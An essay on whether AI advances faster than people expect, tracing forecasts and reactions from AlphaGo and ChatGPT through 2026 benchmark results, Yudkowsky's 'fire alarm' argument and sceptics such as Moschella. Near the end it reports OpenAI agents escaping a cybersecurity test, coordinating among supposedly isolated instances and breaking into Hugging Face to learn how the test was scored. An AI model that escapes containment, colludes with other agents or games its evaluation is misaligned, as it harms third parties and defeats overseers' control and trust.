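# Is AI progress faster than people expect? The argument from AlphaGo to ChatGPT and after

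## The two events and the question they raised

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google bought in 2014, built the program. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that converses in ordinary written language. Both events surprised many of the people who followed them, and commentators have cited them ever since in an argument over whether AI is advancing faster or slower than people expect. The argument is hard to settle partly because the people in it use "expect" and "progress" in several senses.

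### Go, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The rules are simple, but the number of possible games is enormous. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's own account of AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves a turn and 150 turns a game for Go, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns for chess. Based on these figures, the number of possible games has about 360 digits for Go and about 124 for chess.

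No computer can search through every possible game of chess or Go. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula. That was enough for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go players judge a position largely by feel, and researchers doubted that anyone could capture that judgement in a usable formula. The best Go programs before AlphaGo therefore played out thousands of partly random games from a given position and favoured the moves that won most often. This brought them to the level of a strong amateur.

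AlphaGo kept the sampling and added two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. DeepMind trained a "policy network" to pick out the few moves worth examining at each turn, using some 30 million positions from human games. It also trained a "value network" to estimate from the board alone who would win, using positions from games that AlphaGo had played against itself. With these estimates, the program didn't have to look as far ahead. In a tournament against other Go programs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games.

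DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, the European champion, to its London office. The referee, the treasurer of the British Go Association, recalls in Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that DeepMind would not tell him what the job was until he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Between 5 and 9 October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace, but both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. *AlphaGo*, by DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), announced the result on 27 January 2016. For more than three months, anyone outside a small circle who wrote about the future of computer Go did not know that a professional had already lost.

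The announcement also named AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. *AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020), a history for the Computer History Museum, lists him as the second-ranked international player in 2016. The match took place in Seoul for a prize of $1 million. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March. "I'm in shock," Lee said afterwards, as Chouard reported from Seoul in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. AlphaGo decided the match by winning again on 10 and 12 March. Lee won the fourth game on 13 March, after a 78th move that the commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo won the last on 15 March.

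The match drew a mass audience in East Asia, but the audience's exact size is uncertain. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) gives the usual figure of over 200 million viewers, which is DeepMind's own estimate, and cites no count. Just after the match, Google wrote that "tens of millions" had watched live streams in China, and gave 200 million as the number of page views for a hashtag about the match on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. The English-language audience was far smaller. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records a YouTube peak of 99,896 simultaneous viewers for the first game.

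### ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback. Users typed a question or an instruction, got a written answer, and could then ask for more detail, object or change the subject in the same conversation. In one of OpenAI's samples, a programmer pastes in code that does not work, and ChatGPT asks for more context before suggesting a likely fault and a fix. In another, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506 before answering hypothetically, whereas InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, describes how much he enjoyed the visit.

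People needed no training to use ChatGPT. In *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?*, Metz (2022) described a researcher's seven-year-old daughter asking it what trigonometry was good for and where black holes came from. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, could fail a question in one wording and answer it in another, and was often long-winded.

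By OpenAI's count, a million people used ChatGPT within five days of its release. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that the bank UBS, using web traffic data, estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after the release. UBS called this the fastest growth of any consumer application in history. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) says TikTok took nine months to reach the same number and Instagram about two and a half years. It also cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 14 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023.

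### Three meanings of "expected"

People who say that AlphaGo or ChatGPT came earlier than expected may mean earlier than the public expected, as measured by a survey. That survey must have been taken before the event. Surveys taken afterwards usually measure other things. The Pew poll, for instance, measured how many Americans had used ChatGPT, not whether they had expected anything like it.

The expectation may also be a recorded forecast, meaning a dated prediction that an expert or forecaster wrote down before the event. Such a forecast is valuable because everyone can see when it is wrong. Lee Sedol made a public one before his match against AlphaGo. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reports that he first predicted he would win 5–0, then changed his prediction to 4–1 after learning more about how AlphaGo worked. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

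A bet inside OpenAI comes close to the same standard. Willison (2023) quotes a press account in which employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, a tenth of the number of users it gained in five days. The employees guessed beforehand, but nobody has published a record of the guesses, and the public knows of them only from what one employee told a reporter about a year later.

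Most often, though, "expected" refers to what observers later recall that they or others thought. Such memories are weak evidence, because people already know how things turned out and the wording tends to shift with retelling. In January 2016 Silver and colleagues wrote that a win over a human professional, such as Fan Hui, had been thought at least a decade away. In March Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the defeat of Lee Sedol, a much stronger player, had come a decade "earlier than many predicted". *AlphaGo*, a later summary by Google DeepMind, attributes the prediction to "experts" in general rather than to "many". Whether written forecasts support any of these versions is a separate question.

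People do not always remember AI progress as fast. In the week after ChatGPT's release, the technology columnist Kevin Roose told Lopez, in *ChatGPT is Social Medias Newest Star*, that many of AI's promised benefits had been "eternally five years away". He was recalling a long run of disappointments just as the technology had, in his view, finally become real to people.

### Three meanings of "progress"

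Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, such as beating a professional at Go or finding a fault in a piece of code. Adoption is how many people and organisations use it, and how often. Impact is what that use changes in the economy or society, such as how doctors diagnose or how many people a firm employs.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a real advance in handling ambiguous language. IBM then tried to use it for medical diagnosis. As Hsu recounts, Watson had trouble with inconsistently written health records and with drawing insights from new medical literature, and it did not succeed in medical practice.

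Go AI became much stronger in 2016 but was hardly adopted. AlphaGo went from unproven against the best players to beating one of them 4–1. Yet professional players could not get hold of it, and one who commented on the last game in Seoul was still looking forward to the day when he could use it at home for study. So two people could agree on every fact about that year and still disagree about whether AI had moved quickly.

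With ChatGPT the order is almost reversed. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, but the huge audience arrived only after 30 November. Measuring progress by users therefore dates the leap to that winter, although a good part of the gain in capability had come months earlier, when few people were paying attention. The OpenAI employees who lost their bet knew what the system could do but misjudged how many people would use it.

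### Terms for comparing forecasts with events

A median forecast is the middle value of a group's predictions. When forecasters predict a date, they usually give the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If five people answer 2018, 2020, 2026, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2026, and it would still be 2026 if the last person had said 2040 instead of 2060.

An event that arrives before its median forecast date does not by itself prove the forecasters wrong, because about half of all events should arrive early. Suppose a forecaster puts the median date for some achievement ten years away and gives it the same chance of happening each year if it has not happened yet. That chance is about 6.7 percent a year. Even if the forecaster makes this forecast for fifteen unrelated achievements and judges them all perfectly, about one should arrive within the first year,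 some nine years before its median date, and that one is likely to get the headlines.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the things given a 10 percent chance come true. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so the result in Seoul alone cannot show whether anyone was well calibrated about AI. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and is usually not a specialist in the subject being forecast.

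A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems and compare them from year to year. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's policy network this way, by having it predict the moves of strong human players in positions it had not seen in training. It got 57 percent right, while the best earlier result from another group was 44.4 percent. Benchmarks measure capability, so a high score may be little evidence of adoption or impact.

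### The question and three answers to it

People immediately drew conclusions about the pace of AI. After Lee had lost only one game, the computer scientist Bart Selman told Conn that the win suggested progress was "clearly accelerating". After the match, Google wrote that the result had surprised everyone, including its own team, but called it a small though significant step and said machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities were a long way off. In December 2022, Roose (2022) noted that OpenAI was rumoured to have a stronger model on the way and ended his column on ChatGPT with "We are not ready." These judgements about where AI was heading were all made within days of a surprise. They raise the question of how far the impression that AI is moving faster or slower than expected can be trusted as a forecast.

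Three views dominate the discussion. The first is that AI systems keep passing milestones well before most people, including experts, thought they would, and that we should expect this to continue. The second is that AI progress is slower than the excitement suggests, because the public sees impressive demonstrations years before dependable products and economic effects arrive, if they come at all. The third is that anyone who looked at the computing power, data, money and research effort going into the field could have foreseen the advances, so people's surprise reflects what they were paying attention to more than how fast AI was moving.

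## The view that AI keeps arriving sooner than expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a sign that advanced AI might be close. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. In a Facebook post on 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo and six weeks before the match in Seoul, he wrote that people occasionally asked him for such signs. He said AlphaGo was one, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or self-driving cars.

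Yudkowsky's reason had to do with AlphaGo's method, which worried him more than the win itself. Its neural networks had learned to do the job of a Go player's intuition, and a single network design had recently learned to play many old computer games. He took this as a hint that human intelligence is less complicated than it looks, and that researchers already had some of its basic parts.

He also wrote that AlphaGo was at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go, and credited DeepMind's scientists with the observation. But they had written about how far off people thought such a win was, not about the trend. Anyone can check a trend against the ratings of earlier programs, but people's expectations are harder to establish.

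### "No fire alarm"

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published a longer essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", about how much warning people will get before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.

The title refers to an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire but makes it socially safe to leave the building. He thought no advance in AI would ever serve as such a signal, because people could dispute what each one meant.

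He also argued that big inventions often look decades away only a few years before they arrive, even to the people working on them. Someone who can't see how to build something will call it fifty years off, and it feels just as distant when it is only two years away. The best-informed group's progress determines when an invention arrives, but everyone else judges by what they themselves know. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools, although he roughly estimated that a machine learning graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

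Yudkowsky had tried this out on a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. They named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50 to 60 percent at the time. Within months one had reached about 70, which was closer to the forecast threshold but still below it when Yudkowsky wrote.

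None of this implies that AI will come early. Yudkowsky points out that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was right. He concludes that how far off a technology feels is very little guide to when it will arrive, and that hardly anyone can predict the timing more than a year or two ahead. He had also become more guarded about AlphaGo, and now wrote that nobody knew whether a computer Go champion was a reliable sign of AGI within ten years.

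### The Wright brothers and Fermi

The essay's best-known examples are of people misjudging their own inventions. In 1901, Yudkowsky writes, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Great Aviation Quotes traces the remark to a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, seven years after the conversation. Fred C. Kelly, the brothers' biographer, instead has Wilbur saying on the way home from the 1901 glider trials that man would not fly in a thousand years. O'Malley reproduces the passage in *It was encouraging to learn*.

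Wilbur Wright sounded more hopeful in a letter of May 1900, before the trials, when he told the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. He may well have despaired for a while in 1901, but that is weak evidence that he held a settled forecast.

The Wrights' contemporaries make better examples. According to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, a *New York Times* editorial in 1903, the year of the first flight, said a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away. That forecast was printed at the time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Most people also learned of the invention late. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* describes the crowds who first saw the Wrights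 fly in 1908, more than four years after their first flight. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that outsiders can think something is impossible when someone has already built it.

His other main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was supposedly 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Fermi achieved one in Chicago on 2 December 1942, according to a plaque quoted in Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*. The 90 percent figure comes from a conversation with a fellow physicist, Isidor Rabi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then called a chain reaction a remote possibility, then said that by remote he meant 10 percent. Yudkowsky co-wrote the book, so this account is not independent confirmation.

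Even if Fermi said exactly this, he was guessing whether a chain reaction was possible at all, not when one would be achieved, and nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom gives off. If he gave something a 10 percent chance and it happened, that one case does not show that he judged badly. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later called nuclear power fifty years away, which would support his argument much better, but he admits that he did not keep the citation.

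Ernest Rutherford is a stronger example. In 1933 he dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, counts nine years from that remark to Fermi's reactor. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, however, Rutherford stressed that he was speaking of the means and knowledge then available, which is the habit Yudkowsky describes in AI researchers. Other physicists had shared his doubts. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) examined four decades of opinion about harnessing atomic energy, partly to explain why the discovery of fission was such a surprise.

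So the history supports Yudkowsky, though less neatly than he tells it. He also picked inventions he knew had arrived, and he doesn't say how many others experts thought were close but came late.

### Roose, Cowen and the surprised experts

Roose (2022) brought the argument to newspaper readers in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, three months before ChatGPT's release. He had been trying DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions, and he used AlphaGo to show how far AI had come. He wrote that AlphaGo had been the biggest story in the field five years earlier, but that winning at Go was a "fun party trick". Since then, DeepMind had built AlphaFold, a descendant of AlphaGo, which had predicted the structures of nearly all the 200 million known proteins. People were using the language model GPT-3 to write marketing emails, and more than a million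 had signed up for Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code.

Roose cites Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2020 estimated a 15 percent chance of "transformational" AI by 2036, meaning AI that could, for instance, eliminate most white-collar office jobs. By 2022 she had raised her estimate to 35 percent. Both estimates were on record, so they show that progress surprised at least one specialist who already expected a lot of it. For other people's expectations, Roose relies mostly on his sense of how the conversation in Silicon Valley was changing.

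Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, went further in a January 2023 Bloomberg column. He introduced it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *AI Is Improving Faster Than Most Humans Realize*, and TechCentral reprinted it. His main example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that, by his account, became the best chess player ever after about four hours of playing against itself. Cowen granted that language models could not improve that quickly, but he thought they also advanced in leaps. GPT-2 had not impressed him in 2019, GPT-3 had intrigued him in 2020, and ChatGPT impressed him very much. ChatGPT had just got a D on a colleague's undergraduate economics exam, while a newer model from Anthropic had passed a graduate law and economics exam that was graded blind.

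Cowen's headline is about "most humans", but his evidence about what people realize comes from his own acquaintances, whom he divides into three groups: those unaware of language models, those who complain about the current ones, and those with "some inkling" of what is coming.

Later in 2023, some well-known scientists said AI had surprised them. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper quote two of them in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long predicted slow progress, said he had thought anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. The speed of recent progress had caught him "completely" off guard, and he spoke of "a certain kind of terror". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee that the leap in systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

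Both men were describing their expectations after the event. But they were admitting their own mistakes, and Hofstadter's scepticism was well known, so their accounts deserve more weight than the usual remark that "experts" were surprised. Bengio's mention of "many others" is closer to that kind of remark.

### The argument in steps

Taken together, these writers make an argument that runs as follows:

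1. People expected some advance in AI to be far off.
2. It came sooner.
3. So people's expectations about AI generally run late.
4. So more advances will come sooner than people now expect.

They argue for different parts of it and assume the rest.

| Author | Did people expect it later? | Are more surprises coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | Relies on DeepMind's paper | Argues that they are, because AlphaGo's method looked general |
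| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Argues from flight and nuclear energy that a feeling of distance is a poor guide | Argues that nobody can date AGI with confidence |
| Roose, 2022 | Mostly assumes it, but cites Cotra's revised estimate | Reports that many experts think so, and takes no side |
| Cowen, 2023 | Assumes it, from people he knows | Argues from AlphaZero and successive GPT models |
| Hofstadter and Bengio, 2023 | Report their own surprise | Hofstadter fears an oncoming "tsunami"; Bengio's quoted remark is only about the past |
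| Cotra and Piper, 2023 | Argue from forecasts written in advance | Argue from growing spending on AI |

Cotra and Piper come closest to arguing for the whole chain. They compare forecasters' recorded predictions with what language models then did, and they give a separate reason why forecasters would err in the same direction again. In a 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. (A training run is the long computation that produces a model.) Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025, and thought that much spending would probably bring another leap in ability. Without such a reason, the last step is weak, because people surprised by one advance may adjust their expectations, or even overshoot.

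### How long the hard benchmarks lasted

The evidence for this view was much stronger by 2026. AI systems' scores on some of the hardest benchmarks had risen from almost zero to nearly perfect in little more than a year.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. By September 2026, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best systems apart. The two percentages come from slightly different tests, because Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected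 set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The correction can explain at most a small part of the rise.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark in March 2026. It has 135 small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no prior knowledge solved all of the games, while every leading AI model scored below 1 percent. The best score in ARC Prize's revised paper was 0.50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent by July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

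The scoring exaggerates how steep this climb was, because halving the number of moves a model takes can quadruple its score. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a good human player needs by the number the model needs, then squares the result. A model that needs four times as many moves as the human gets about 6 percent for the level, and one that needs twice as many gets 25 percent.

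The software around the model, or harness, also affects scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material to save space. With those settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's 62.7 percent comes from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's own software, according to EconoTimes's *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

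Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

Even with these reservations, progress was very fast, though at least one writer had expected the rise on ARC-AGI-3. In July the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. Two months later, Astra was well on the way. In March, though, every model had scored below 1 percent, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

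### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, made the argument to the general public in an essay on X titled "Something Big Is Happening". X counted 73 million views within two days, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) says X's count is not always reliable. Brown, in *AI Industry’s Big Flaw*, describes the essay as a rallying cry to people who can't tell AI products apart.

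In *Something big is happening in AI*, shortened for *Fortune*, Shumer (2026) compares the moment to February 2020, when few people took Covid seriously. He writes that he can now describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that is usually perfect. He thinks most people have missed this because they tried ChatGPT in 2023 or 2024, or use free versions that are more than a year behind. He expects lawyers, accountants and other office workers to go through what programmers just have. His evidence about other professions is thin, consisting largely of anecdotes about a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons not to use AI and a managing partner at a large law firm who uses it for hours every day.

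Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, replied in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that Shumer had offered no data on how often the new tools make mistakes. Shumer had also cited a well-known measure from the research group METR, the length of task that an AI model can complete. Marcus objected that Shumer had left out that the model only has to succeed half the time and that the tasks involve coding. He quoted Piper, who had found Anthropic's coding tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It had once deleted the correct sound recordings from her app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones. But Marcus agreed that something had changed recently and that programmers could now leave more of the work to AI.

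Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted Shumer's claim about what AI could do but disputed his conclusions. They saw tools that let anyone build software as an opportunity, and thought that comparing them to a pandemic would frighten legislators into restricting them. They disagreed with Shumer about the impact of AI, whereas Marcus disagreed with him about its reliability. Neither reply offered evidence about what most people had expected.

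### What they predicted themselves

These writers criticise other people's expectations, so it is fair to look at their own.

| Prediction | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, January 2016: the next sign may be a jump in machine programming | No. It has no date, and nothing says how large the jump must be |
| Roose, August 2022: most photos, videos and text we encounter online could be AI-generated "in a few years" | No. "Could" and "a few years" leave too much room |
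| Cowen, January 2023: GPT-4 will arrive, possibly in the first half of the year | Yes, and OpenAI released it that March |
| Cowen, January 2023: AI will not lead to mass unemployment | No. It has no date or threshold |
| Cotra, 2023: the largest training run will probably pass $1 billion by 2025 | In principle, if companies disclose their costs |
| Shumer, February 2026: if AI "kind of works" at a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months | Only in part. The deadline has passed, but he named no set of tasks and no standard |
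| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as Shumer reports him: AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years | Yes, once the period is over, given an agreed way to count the jobs |

Yudkowsky's prediction about programming looks good in hindsight. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, describes November 2025 as an inflection point, when new models made coding agents noticeably more useful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) presented a programming model that had helped create itself. Yudkowsky had named programming nearly ten years earlier, when the AI in the news was playing Go. But his wording was so loose that people could also have called the prediction correct in 2021, when Copilot came out, and it would not have been wrong if these advances had come as late as 2035.

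One passage in his 2017 essay now looks wrong. He listed things that might convince leading researchers that AGI was near, including an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and added that such an AI would already be AGI. Five years later, ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to a great many people, but OpenAI released it as a research preview and did not call it an AGI. His broader prediction, that no advance short of AGI would get everyone to agree AGI was close, has held up so far.

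Cowen wrote in his column that he had no prediction for the rate of improvement. He forecast a release date for GPT-4, and Cotra forecast a budget. None of these writers named a specific task that they were confident AI would be able to do by a specific date, which would have answered the counterpart of Yudkowsky's question to his panel.

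## The view that AI is slower than the excitement about it

David Moschella also started from AlphaGo, but he argued in *Slow Progress Is Taking the Fear Out of Artificial Intelligence* (2 December 2022) that progress since then had fallen short of what people expected. The piece was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank where Moschella is now a fellow. He once ran worldwide research at IDC, a technology market research firm.

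Moschella does not mention ChatGPT, which had come out two days earlier. His only footnote cites a web page he looked up on 30 November, the day of the release. The timing makes the essay a useful record of what an informed sceptic believed just before chatbots reached the public.

### Six years without a game-changer

Moschella agreed that 2016 was a turning point. AI researchers had finally found a formula that worked in many fields. The internet supplied training data, cloud computing made processing power cheap, and the web let companies offer new services to everyone at once. People then forecast imminent breakthroughs in biology, self-driving cars, automated customer service and expert systems for doctors and lawyers. Six years later he saw many useful applications, such as translation and speech recognition, but wrote that "truly disruptive advances have yet to occur" and that the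 pace had been "much more evolutionary than revolutionary".

Most of his evidence was commercial. He named two prominent winners from AI, the chip maker Nvidia and, arguably, TikTok, but thought neither had changed business or society in the way enthusiasts had imagined. Google was supposed to lead the field, but it had launched its main products, including Search, Gmail and Maps, before the era of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that AlphaGo used. Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri had affected the market far less than Microsoft Office or web browsers had.

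The point about Google is weak, because a product's launch date is poor evidence of the technology it uses now. Google launched Translate in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks ten years later. Moschella also left out AlphaFold, although biology was on his list of promised breakthroughs. Still, at the end of 2022 it was hard to name an industry that deep learning had overturned.

He listed twelve fears about AI, from mass unemployment to machines taking control of society, and argued that each becomes less frightening when its effects are spread over enough years. People then have time to watch what happens to jobs, correct biased data and learn to distrust faked videos. In his view, Covid had shown the danger of making big decisions in a hurry, and AI's slow pace meant policymakers did not have to. He therefore saw no need to slow AI down and every reason to speed it up, "at least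 for now".

### How the essay has aged

Some of Moschella's answers to the twelve fears can be checked against events, but others cannot turn out wrong, such as his remark that only time will tell whether AI increases inequality.

| Moschella, December 2022 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia is not the game-changer that enthusiasts imagined | Aged badly |
| AI assistants matter far less in the market than Office or web browsers | Aged badly, because of ChatGPT |
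| Computers are "pretty stupid in general situations" | Aged badly: a single model can now hold a conversation, write software and solve very hard mathematics |
| We can wait and see how jobs change | Held so far for workers as a whole, but less clearly for the youngest |
| It may be impossible for any country to keep a decisive lead in AI | Held so far |
| People still greatly value winning at chess and Go | Held |
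| Organisations will "surely" be accountable for their AI systems | Open |
| General machine intelligence that surpasses humans is a very long way off, if it ever comes | Open: nobody has shown such a system, but he gave no date |
| AI systems turning against humans may well remain science fiction | Aged badly in part |
| In five or ten years we will know which fears are real problems | Open until at least December 2027 |

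The first three statements were defensible descriptions of 2022. They look worse now because Moschella based a policy on the assumption that the pace would last. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to *Fortune*'s *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

His view has held up better on jobs. The Washington Examiner's *The AI ‘job apocalypse’ that never came* cites researchers at the Yale Budget Lab who found no discernible disruption across the American economy in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, agree about the workforce as a whole, but found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.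 In April, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, still counted three competing views, that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones.

Moschella's twelfth fear was that AI systems would "go rogue", take control of society and make humans expendable. The first part now has a real example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack was apparently meant to find out how the test was scored, not to take control of society.

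The incident also matters for accountability, because people can't hold a company accountable for an incident they haven't heard about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that companies might not report such events, and gives two earlier incidents, in May and June 2026, that came to light only later.

### What Moschella changed and what he kept

Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and in June 2023 Moschella replied with ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*. According to ITIF's summary, he thought AI development should go ahead unless serious problems suddenly emerged. His argument now relied less on AI progress being slow.

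In ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (September 2025), he granted that AI had made "rapid progress in the last few years" and called the latest systems amazing and highly useful. He still described AI as "evolutionary", but where in 2022 he had meant that results were arriving slowly, he now meant that the ideas were old. He wrote that Alan Turing had written about algorithms in the 1930s, that the mathematics of neural networks dated from the 1940s, and that AlphaGo was one more step. He attributed the recent gains to more data and cheaper computing, with no fundamental breakthrough.

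Calling AI evolutionary because it builds on earlier work doesn't show how fast it is advancing. The atomic bomb was evolutionary in the same sense, since physicists had been studying radioactivity for nearly fifty years when the first one exploded.

He also softened his view of general machine intelligence. He had thought it was a very long way off, if it ever came, but now he expected the line between narrow and general AI to fade, with no single moment when the world agrees that AGI has arrived. If he is right, it may never be clear whether his 2022 forecast was correct.

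He still had doubts about AI's impact. He did not expect AI to match what electricity had done for society, and thought that even matching the internet's effect between 1995 and 2020 would be very hard. He wrote that getting online had changed most consumers' lives more than moving from Google searches to AI prompts. He also still opposed stringent regulation. If progress was rapid, he could no longer argue for patience on the grounds that change was slow, so he argued instead that people had managed the risks of earlier technologies by adjusting the rules as they went.

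### Cars and radiologists

Forecasts that proved much too early make a stronger case than Moschella's list of products. On 16 August 2016, five months after the match in Seoul, Ford said it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle working in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It had no such service that year, and its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", but it had none at the end of 2020.

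Driverless taxis arrived later and in far smaller numbers than predicted. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities. According to Semafor, it recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Semafor attributes the slow rollout to caution and cites a 2017 RAND Corporation report, which estimated that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting for much better ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. So part of the delay came from a choice about how safe the cars had to be before release. But Ford and Tesla missed their dates mainly because they could not build a car that drove itself reliably.

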